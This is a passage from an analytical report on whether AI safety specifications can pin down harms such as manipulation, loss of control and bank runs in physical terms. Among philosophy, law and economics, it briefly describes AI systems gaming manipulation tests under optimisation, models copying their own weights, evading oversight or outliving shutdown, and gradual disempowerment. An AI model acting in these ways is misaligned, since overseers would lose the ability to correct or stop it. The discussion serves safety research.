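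Sometimes there is no physical object to describe. In his 1995 book, Searle wrote that money must have some physical realisation, even if it is only a blip on a computer disk. In Smith and Searle's exchange *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), Barry Smith objects that the blip is only a record of money, since nobody can buy anything with a blip. A debt can exist without any record, and destroying its record doesn't cancel it. Searle answers that an institutional fact can outlast the event that created it, as a promise made on Tuesday still binds on Friday. He has since written that most money has no physical existence as such. A debt may still supervene on the physical world, since it depends on what people did in the past, but no sensor can measure it directly.

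Smith also imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars. Everyone there treats the notes as money, but they are mistaken, and an American bank would identify the notes as fake. Searle replies that even this mistake depends on acceptance, because people have agreed on criteria for a real dollar, and those criteria override what the Albanians do. On either view, a specification can't define money as whatever paper people exchange. It has to identify the criteria that have authority, and those can change overnight. For example, when a government withdraws a banknote from circulation, people can no longer spend it, even though the paper is the same.

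### Defining a harm by what it does

Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisability to argue against Fodor. According to McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed*, which rejects the argument, Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) concluded that kinds with many different physical forms are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". In his reply, Fodor asked the question that became the title of Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009). This part of the dispute is of little help to a safety engineer, because a harm is just as harmful if it isn't a proper scientific kind.

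Kim's later account, functional reduction, is more useful. The first step is to define a property by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Scientists then look for the physical structures that play this role in a particular kind of system, and explain how they do it. A gene, for example, is whatever passes traits from parents to offspring, and biologists found that stretches of DNA do this. If another kind of organism used a different molecule, the definition would still apply, and biologists would only have to repeat the search for the structure.

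Extortion might be defined without an endless list of examples, as a message that makes someone expect a loss unless they pay, from a sender who intends that effect. A layered world model can include terms like these, so premise 2 is too strict if it requires every specification to mention particles or forces. The model still needs a rule that translates detailed physical states into "expects a loss" and "pays".

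Designers of engineered devices can supply that rule because they decide which physical states play the role, such as which voltages count as a valid password. But nobody can identify the brain states that amount to a particular reader expecting a particular loss, and if Burge is right, the brain alone doesn't determine what the reader expects. Paying also depends on what a community accepts as payment. Functional reduction therefore gives the definition a workable form, but doesn't specify the physical states where people are involved.

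### Patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a different reason to think that beliefs are part of the physical world. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's state at the next step depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. A group of five cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after 400 steps without calculating the state of every cell.

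Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. He argues that beliefs and desires are such patterns, because people use them to predict behaviour that would be hopeless to calculate particle by particle. This answers the worry that manipulation might be one of the sets with no short description. People often recognise manipulation and agree about it, so there is probably a manageable way to identify it.

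However, the short description people use refers to beliefs and intentions, not physical quantities. Nobody has defined a belief in physical terms as exactly as a glider is defined in terms of cells. Dennett also allows patterns to be noisy. A prediction about a glider fails if the glider hits debris, and predictions based on someone's beliefs fail more often. In everyday life, occasional errors are acceptable because the predictions are fast, but a proof has to cover the exceptions. Dennett even accepts that two observers may find different patterns of belief in the same behaviour, with no further fact to settle who is right.

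### A reliable test instead of a translation

A machine that counts banknotes can detect forgeries without a definition of money, because it checks features that are hard to copy, such as size, ink and magnetic markings. A specification could likewise use a physical test without defining the harm, so premise 1 is also too strong. Let *S* be the set of trajectories without the harm and *T* the set of trajectories that pass the test. If every trajectory in *T* is also in *S*, proving that the AI system stays within *T* is enough to rule out the harm. The test may still reject many harmless trajectories, just as a counting machine may reject a genuine note with a torn corner.

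Whoever proposes the test still has to show that *T* lies inside *S*. For harms that depend on beliefs and institutions, showing this requires evidence about people, so a narrower version of the social question remains.

Tests can also stop working when someone tries to pass them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement well in normal situations and still fail reliably once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Forgers, for example, study what banknote-counting machines check and reproduce it. If training rewards passing a test for manipulation, an AI system with strong planning abilities could similarly learn to meet the test's criteria while still manipulating people, even without intending to. The paper concludes that a specification for such a system may have to be highly accurate. This matters most when a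 test relies on correlation, as it would if a neural network had learned it from examples.

### Why contact limits work for robots

Some robots work beside people without a fence between them. For these, the International Organization for Standardization has published limits on force and pressure in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016), with separate values for different parts of the body. In simplified form, the rule is:

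*For every part of the body r and every time t, the contact force on r is at most F(r) and the contact pressure on r is at most p(r).*

Limits on force and pressure are both necessary. A force of 100 newtons, about the weight of ten kilograms, produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre if a padded surface spreads it over ten square centimetres, but 500 if it acts through an edge of 0.2 square centimetres.

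The arguments about money and meaning cause little trouble here. A robot might hit someone because of a programming error, a failed sensor or a hacker, and the list of possible causes is as open-ended as Fodor's list of monetary exchanges. But they all have to act through force on the body, so the rule can limit the force regardless of the cause. Skin and bone also respond to pressure in much the same way whatever the person believes and whatever the robot's owner intended. People differ in how much force they can withstand, but a low limit can allow for this, though it makes the robot slower.

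People still had to decide how much pain or injury is acceptable, because the answer can't be derived from physics. But once they have set a numerical limit, an engineer can apply it without consulting anyone's beliefs.

The rule covers only harm through contact. A robot that gently hands a patient the wrong medicine stays within every limit. *Open questions in physical AI safety* describes preventing bumps as a solved problem and criticizes current safety work for putting no safeguards on the decisions of the AI model that controls the robot.

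### "Never give harmful advice"

Advice does harm through the reader's decisions, so it has no equivalent of contact force. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for most adults but dangerous for someone who has liver disease or has already taken another medicine with the same ingredient. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues say a robust formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

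They add that "harm" is vague, so people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether someone was harmed. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the examples of amputating a limb to save a life and of chemotherapy that prolongs life but makes it worse. Some trajectories therefore don't clearly belong to either set. A cautious specification could forbid all the doubtful ones. A robot arm would still be nearly as useful, but a medical chatbot might be unable to give much of the advice that seriously ill people need.

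Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a rule that the AI system must never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. This could make the world model much simpler, but the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult for a black box. The system could also follow the rule and still recommend a dangerous dose if it believed the dose was safe.

Formal definitions of harm exist. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's verdict that attempts to explain the nature of harm are "a mess", and proposes a definition that compares a person's actual outcome with a default level of well-being. The definition uses causal models, which represent how some variables depend on others. It is precise enough for a proof, but it isn't physical, because someone has to choose the default. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated, for instance,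 whether this counts as harm may depend on whether the patient could normally expect treatment. In the paper's example of an autonomous vehicle, the causal model is fairly simple, but it is far from clear whether a man named Bob was harmed, or by whom.

### Does information theory rule out a complete definition?

Young goes further and claims to prove that any specification of harm is necessarily incomplete. The argument treats the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless as a random variable *O*, and the specification as another variable *I*. The entropy *H(O)* measures, in bits, how uncertain the true answer is before anyone consults the specification. If half of all cases are harmful, it is one bit. The mutual information *I(O;I)* measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that whenever harm is defined outside the specification,

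*I(O;I) < H(O).*

In standard information theory, mutual information can equal entropy. The exact relation is

*I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I),*

where *H(O|I)* is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification. The two sides of Young's inequality are equal if nothing remains uncertain, so the theorem amounts to saying that something always does.

The proof sketch assumes its conclusion when it states that *O* is external and therefore contains information missing from *I*. If a coin lands in one room and an accurate camera sends the result to another, the record is external to the coin but still contains the full bit. The paper's explanation of how to test the inequality even uses "less than or equal to", which allows a complete specification.

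The later paper *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) derives the strict inequality from the data processing inequality and the externality of harm. Under the data processing inequality, processing evidence can't add information about its source. If people write a specification from evidence *E*, then *I(O;I)* is at most *I(O;E)*. Because this bound allows the two to be equal, the strict inequality still depends on the assumption about externality. Young acknowledges in the first paper that critics could challenge its assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

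A safety specification doesn't need to be complete, so even a valid theorem would show less than it seems to. Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio *I(O;I)/H(O)*, where a higher value means a better aligned system. But a specification that labels every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful scores a perfect 1, because anyone could recover the truth by reversing the labels. A specification that forbids everything scores 0, although it lets no harm through. Mutual information doesn't distinguish errors that cause harm from errors that only waste opportunities.

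A weaker version of Young's argument still holds, and it needs no impossibility theorem. Young defines the semantic entropy of a word as the entropy of the different meanings people give it. If half of a population understood "harm" as physical injury, a quarter as emotional distress and a quarter as economic damage, the word's semantic entropy would be 1.5 bits. No single definition could match all three meanings, so someone would have to choose among them or forbid everything that counts as harm under any of them. The argument applies less to physical injuries, which Young suggests may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

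Although Young criticises harm specifications, the later paper favours physical limits, which brings Young close to Tegmark and Omohundro's position. The paper proposes hardware that restricts a machine's speed, force and operational reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds to the current regardless of anyone's intentions. But Young presents this as an agenda for embodied AI, meaning systems with a physical body such as robots, and limiting force would not make a chatbot's advice less harmful.

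## How manipulation, loss of control and economic disruption are defined

Regulators and AI companies have to decide which chatbots are too dangerous to release, even without a physical definition of harm. Their definitions of manipulation and loss of control are the closest thing to an existing safety specification for these risks. Some terms in the definitions refer to physical quantities, such as the length of a flash on a screen. Others refer to mental states, such as awareness, or to norms and institutions, such as democratic processes. An engineer could give only the physical terms to a verifier without redefining them.

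### Manipulation in European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of harmful manipulation by AI systems. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. First, a company or person must sell, supply or use the system. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, so that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

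| Words in Article 5(1)(a) | What they name |
|---|---|
| "placing on the market" | An institution |
| "beyond a person's consciousness" | A mental state |
| "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | A purpose, and a norm about fair influence |
| "materially distorting the behaviour" | Physical behaviour, compared with a norm |
| "ability to make an informed decision" | A mental capacity |
| "would not have otherwise taken" | What a person would have decided in other circumstances |
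| "significant harm" | Injury, distress or financial loss, above a threshold that a norm sets |

The subliminal techniques come closest to having a physical definition. The Commission's examples include images shown too briefly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear. A designer could rule out many of these by setting a minimum duration for every image and a minimum volume for every sound, similar to the limits on a robot's contact force. Cautious limits could allow for differences in what people notice.

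Such limits would also block some legal uses, because the physical stimulus could be the same in a legal and an illegal system. The guidelines permit a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely consent. They also describe a chatbot that subliminally steers smokers towards quitting, which the ban does not cover because significant harm is unlikely. Still, a specification that forbade all such systems would block little of value.

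The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The wider ban covers more of what people fear from chatbots, but instruments that measure time or sound can't detect a deceptive argument. The guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the reader's decision.

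The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The guidelines note that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, but they exempt incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. Two chatbots could therefore have identical conversations with identical users, and only one might break the law, because its provider had not taken those precautions.

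Enforcers must also judge whether a technique would impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects. The guidelines borrow this idea from consumer law, where the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts use their own judgement about how a typical person would react, not a statistical average, and no particular percentage of people has to fall for the technique. Even perfect data on every European's reactions would therefore not settle the question. The guidelines aren't binding, and according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice. In *Prohibited practices*, its page on the ban, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls for an assessment of each case.

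### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers have looked for criteria that depend less on courts. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Incentive is the most mathematical. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from an AI system's actions to whatever they affect and on to the system's reward. In a system that recommends videos, one path might be:

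*recommendation → user's tastes → clicks → reward*

The system has an incentive to control the user's tastes if changing them would increase its reward. This could happen if users with predictable tastes click more often. Unlike the reward, which is a number in a computer, the tastes belong to a person, and someone has to decide whether to draw arrows to and from them in the diagram. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little influence over people will probably have no incentive to change them. Working out the incentive therefore requires a model of the users as well as the system.

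*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defines intent without assuming a human-like mind. Under its definition, a system intends a behaviour if the system "can be understood" as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This separates systematic patterns from accidents. Intent in this sense is also a property of the AI system, whose computations engineers can record in full, so it may be easier to check than a user's state of mind. The definition is difficult to apply because two observers may understand the same computation differently.

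Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence on them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. A gambler may know exactly how an app keeps him playing and still be unable to stop. Article 5 can apply to such cases, since its ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist.

Harm, the fourth criterion, requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared, so it inherits the problem of choosing a default.

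### Thresholds for the most capable models

The EU also has a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A computer can count how many people receive a message, but whether someone is a high-stakes decision-maker depends on their office, so a message that might qualify when sent to a finance minister might not qualify if sent after she resigns.

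Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities allow it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. The change must also be reasonably likely to add severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It doesn't define "manipulative", and the rest of the wording can't substitute for a definition. A model that persuaded millions of people to accept a safe vaccine would also change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially, so someone still has to judge the method or the outcome to distinguish this from harmful manipulation.

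### What researchers can measure

Experiments with human subjects show which parts of these definitions researchers can quantify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read cards that argued for one side. The other two talked to the model, which had a hidden goal such as winning support for a policy. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent facts.

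Participants marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who crossed the midpoint towards the model's goal, for example from 40 to 65, counted as having flipped. The researchers then offered them a chance to act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Participants learned only later that the petition's sponsor was fictitious.

The researchers acknowledge that these measurements capture any persuasion, because a sound argument moves the mark in the same way as a trick. They therefore measured manipulation separately, by counting eight kinds of cue, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, another language model counted the cues, after the researchers had compared its judgements with people's. It found cues in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to use them,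 and in 8.8% when the tested model was given only the goal.

Using more manipulative cues did not reliably change more people's opinions. On public policy, both groups that talked to the model changed their opinions more than the group with the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two model groups. On investment, instructing the model to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views but did not reverse significantly more of them. On health, it did reverse more. In exploratory analyses, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change. A specification that limited the number of cues would therefore not reliably limit their effect, and one that limited the change in opinion would also forbid good teaching.

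The definitions also disagree about individual conversations. Suppose the model has a hidden goal of getting a participant to choose the riskier of two investment funds. It gives only accurate facts and uses none of the eight cues, and the participant follows its advice.

| Definition | Is this manipulation? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026): covert steering towards a hidden objective | Yes | The user doesn't know the goal |
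| Akbulut and colleagues: influence that undermines a person's ability to reason | Unclear | The goal is hidden, but none of the cues appears |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Probably not | Only a bonus of about a dollar is at stake |
| Code of Practice | No | One ordinary participant is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker |

All four answers concern the same text and the same reader, so better measurements of either could not remove the disagreement.

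### Loss of control

The Code of Practice describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Of these three abilities, shutting down seems the most physical. An engineer could require the processors to stop within ten seconds of a valid command, and prove that they will if the hardware behaves as modeled. But a shutdown can fail even if the switch works. If a copy of the model runs on someone else's server, stopping the original leaves the copy running. If hospitals depend on the model to calculate doses, staff may be afraid to stop it even though they can.

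The word "humans" is also ambiguous. A thief who copies a model can direct, modify and shut down the copy, so at least one human controls it. The Code covers this case separately, as a transfer of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". A monitor on a network cable can detect the transfer, but the same data on the same cable would be an ordinary backup if the company had authorised it.

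Other definitions place the boundary elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is concerned with AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, which would not include the thief's copy. Google tracks whether a model's understanding of its situation and ability to evade basic oversight are good enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Testers can look for these abilities before anything goes wrong, so Google doesn't have to identify the moment when control is lost. However, what counts as "significantly" is a matter of judgement.

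Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, says policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what loss of control means. Its report, *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), proposes a graded scale instead of a single threshold.

### Losing control without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI system has to disobey anyone. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, institutions could keep working while becoming less and less responsive to what people want. The changes could reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics and culture, which also affect the economy. The paper argues that people could eventually and permanently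 lose their influence.

Loss of control can happen without any single event that marks it. If a government handed AI systems 1% of the decisions people still make every month, people would make about half of all decisions after 69 months and 30% after ten years. Each transfer might be legal, useful and easy to reverse on its own.

A specification can handle gradual change because it can refer to a whole trajectory. For example, it could require that people always make at least half of the decisions. Choosing what to count is harder. Changing a traffic light and setting a tax rate are each one decision, though they differ in importance. An official who approves every recommendation unread may be making decisions only formally.

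Counting the lives at stake doesn't show which decisions matter for control of society. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions throughout a journey, but its passengers haven't given up that control. They chose the destination, and a legislature can change the rules of the road. The car carries out a task for people, without the authority over them that a governing AI system would have.

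A record of events may not show whether an AI system has authority over a decision or only advises on it. For example, a system may recommend refusing a claim for benefits, and an official may sign the refusal. The system is advising if the law lets her overrule it, but governing if the law requires her to follow it. If she always agrees with the system, the record is the same in both cases.

An authorized decision can also meet the Code's definition of loss of control. If a parliament voted to hand power irrevocably to an AI system, people would no longer be able to direct it, so the definition would apply. Supporters might still call the vote a legitimate use of human control, and examining the hardware would not settle that dispute.

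### Economic disruption and the bank-run model

Economic disruption has the least detailed legal definition of the three harms. The Code of Practice lists "economic security" among the further risks that developers should consider, but doesn't define it. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give financial loss, financial exclusion and economic instability as examples of economic harm. All of these depend on institutions such as property, credit and money.

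Economists have more exact models of particular disruptions. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the best-known model of a bank run. In a simple version, 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that double in value by maturity but return only the original amount if the bank ends them early. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank therefore promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early and divides the rest at maturity among those who wait.

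If *n* people withdraw early, and the bank can pay them all, each person who waits receives

*2 × (100 − 1.25n) / (100 − n).*

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.83 |
| 40 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 0 |

Suppose 25 people need their money early and the other 75 expect one another to wait. Those 75 wait, because waiting pays 1.83 instead of 1.25. But a depositor who expects more than 60 withdrawals does better by withdrawing too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank ends all its projects, pays 80 people and has nothing left for the other 20. Both outcomes are stable, because no depositor could do better by acting differently alone.

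The bank has the same projects, contracts and cash in both cases. The outcome depends on what depositors believe about one another, so even a complete inventory of the bank's assets isn't enough to predict it. If Carroll is right about supervenience, those beliefs are physical states of brains, but bank examiners can't determine them by examining brains.

Self-fulfilling beliefs also complicate the definition of deception. The Code of Practice defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others". Suppose a chatbot tells all of a bank's depositors that the bank is about to fail. The message is false if they ignore it, but becomes true if they all believe it and rush to withdraw their money. Under the Code's definition, the message would not count as deception if it caused the bank to fail.

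Diamond and Dybvig discuss two remedies. The bank could stop payments after the 25th withdrawal, so that the remaining depositors know their money is safe and have no reason to run. A payment system could enforce this as a rule about a channel, without a definition of panic. But if 35 people urgently needed their money that month, ten of them would have to go without it. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem because insured depositors needn't worry about what others do. In the simple model, an insurer that everyone trusts never has to pay for a run, because people's belief in its promise is enough to prevent one.

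The run on Silicon Valley Bank in California began after the bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost about $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about 85% of the bank's deposits.

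Unlike the bank in the model, Silicon Valley Bank had made real losses, because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The losses alone don't explain why it failed when others survived. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated that about 10% of US banks had larger unrecognised losses. Silicon Valley Bank was more unusual in its reliance on deposits above the insurance limit, which only about 1% of banks exceeded. The law didn't guarantee those deposits, so the people who held them had a reason to worry about others withdrawing first that insured customers didn't have. Two days after the bank closed, the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the limit.

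### Which parts instruments could measure

A bank's computers record every withdrawal, and similar records exist for parts of the other two harms.

| Harm | What instruments can record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Length of a flash, volume of a sound, text of a conversation, answers on a scale | Whether the person would have decided differently, and whether the influence was fair |
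| Loss of control | Time from a stop command to shutdown, weights leaving a server | Whether people would dare to give the command, and who had the right to |
| Economic disruption | Withdrawals per hour, prices, cash reserves | What depositors expect, and how they will react to the next message |

These measurements could support useful rules, such as an alarm when customers withdraw a quarter of a bank's deposits in one day. But at Silicon Valley Bank, the alarm would have sounded only once the run was well under way.

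The definitions also contain words of degree, including "appreciably", "reliably" and "significant". A sensor can detect whether a robot's contact force exceeds a limit, but nobody has a comparable sensor for whether a chatbot appreciably impaired someone's decision.

One reason is that all three harms involve comparisons with things that didn't happen. Article 5 refers to a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken. Whether a model can be shut down depends on what would happen if someone gave the command, even if nobody has. A bank run is a disaster partly because depositors would have been better off if they had all waited. Dalrymple's specifications allow such comparisons, but instruments record only what happens.

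Randomised experiments can estimate what would have happened without the chatbot, as Akbulut and colleagues did with the group that read cards. The estimate is an average for the people tested and may not apply to others. In that study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed significant differences. To prove in advance that a chatbot will not cause a bank run, a verifier would need to know how a particular bank's depositors would respond to messages that no experiment has tested.

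## How well people and institutions can be modelled

Regulators could define a bank run as customers withdrawing more than a quarter of a bank's deposits in one day. But to prove that a chatbot won't cause a run, a verifier would still have to predict which messages would lead to one.

Physics can explain how an alarming message about a bank crosses a cable and lights up a depositor's phone. What she does next depends on whether she believes the message, whether she expects other depositors to believe it, and whether the bank reassures her in time. These may all be physical processes, but nobody can measure one depositor's brain in enough detail to calculate her next decision, let alone do so for 100,000 depositors. The world model therefore needs a psychological layer, which describes individual minds, and a social layer, which describes groups, markets, laws and organisations.

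An error in any layer of the model can make the proof's conclusion false. If the model of the phone network is wrong once in a billion messages and the model of the reader is wrong once in a hundred, the combined model is wrong about once in a hundred, so a better model of the network would make almost no difference.

### How errors accumulate

In Dalrymple and colleagues' arithmetic, an error rate of at most ε per step in the world model reduces a guarantee over *n* steps to

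*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

| ε | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 1,000,000 steps | Error-free observations needed to support ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | almost 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | almost 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 3,000,000 |

The last column comes from the same formula. If a model's true error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no error in *N* independent observations is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/ε. Claiming with 95% confidence that a model is wrong at most once in a million steps therefore requires about three million observations without an error.

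The guarantees in the table are lower bounds, because many errors are harmless. If the model predicts that a customer will withdraw $200 and she withdraws $300, the error doesn't endanger the bank. But the formula assumes that the limit ε applies at every step, whatever has happened before. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the best guarantee is 1 − *n*ε, which is zero when ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000.

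### Why nobody can supply ε for a social model

Engineers can estimate a valve model's error rate by testing thousands of valves, but nobody has records of thousands of comparable bank runs. There are plenty of records of individual customers, but a run happens when customers influence one another, so records from ordinary days don't help much in modelling a panic.

It is also hard to tell when a social model is wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a certain message gives each depositor a 2–5% chance of withdrawing everything. If one depositor does so, the prediction may still be right. The prediction is wrong only if the true probability lies outside that range, and nobody can observe that probability.

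Past observations may not apply to the future either. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that conditions will change, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

An error rate measured on ordinary messages is also a poor guide to the error rate on messages that someone has selected. If a model of depositors misjudges one message in a million, an attacker who uses an AI system to search through ten million messages may well find one that the model misjudges. The ε in the formula has to hold for the messages the system sends, including any that an adversary has induced it to send.

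A model of people can be useful without a known ε. It is accurate on average if its typical error is small. It is calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A verified bound is stronger because it requires showing that, under stated assumptions, errors of a certain size can't occur more often than a stated limit.

None of these guarantees the others. A model that predicts "no run" for every bank on every day would be right well over 99.9% of the time and miss every run. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

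### Predicting the course of a life

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, one of the most thorough tests of whether data can predict individual lives. The challenge used a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Using data from birth to age nine, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for the children and their families at age 15. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

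The score was R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entry for school grades scored 0.19, although the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child. R² compares squared errors, so the typical error was √0.81, or 90%, of the error from guessing the average. The best entries in the Challenge did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

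Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term in the basement, where he often played video games. Once his mother noticed, she made him work upstairs again and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died. Charles's move to the basement and the death of Bella's father both happened after the last data the teams could use.

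Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

*prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.*

Learning error arises because an algorithm hasn't found the best prediction for children with a given record. Irreducible error remains even with the best prediction. If two children have identical records but average grades of 2 and 4, the best single prediction is 3, which is off by one grade point for both. Data on more children can reduce only the learning error. Better records of each child could reduce the irreducible error, but the interviews didn't reveal a small set of missing facts that would have greatly improved the predictions.

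"Irreducible" here means irreducible given what the study recorded. A complete physical description of the world when Bella was nine might have contained the causes of her father's death. Nobody can collect such a description, so this possibility doesn't help a verifier.

Because those six outcomes might have been unrepresentative, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected method did no better than guessing the average. Physical characteristics were the easiest to predict, with an R² of 0.62 for height, compared with 0.53 for household income.

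Even for height, the complex methods added little. A model using only a child's sex and height percentile at age nine did as well as the winner. It worked without a theory of how bones grow, because tall children tend to stay tall.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on data from 2,121 families, and they note that newer methods or larger government datasets might predict better. Six years is also a long time to predict ahead, whereas a verifier judging a chatbot's reply may need to predict only the next few minutes.

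### Predicting answers and choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama, to predict short-term behaviour in psychological experiments. The training data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than existing psychological models did. Its predictions also generalised to experiments whose story or structure had been changed.

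Critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that the same method could be fitted to data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs doesn't show whether a system thinks as they do.

A safety engineer can reasonably judge a model by its predictions alone in situations like those in the tests. Engineers also trust a bridge model for loads that nobody has applied, because they know why steel bends and when it breaks. Without a comparable explanation of human choices, a model's success in predicting them in laboratory games is weak evidence that it can predict what someone will do when she has just read that her savings are at risk.

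Other researchers try to simulate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, they gave the transcripts and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer further questions as each person would, excluding questions that overlapped with the information it had received. The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

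| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

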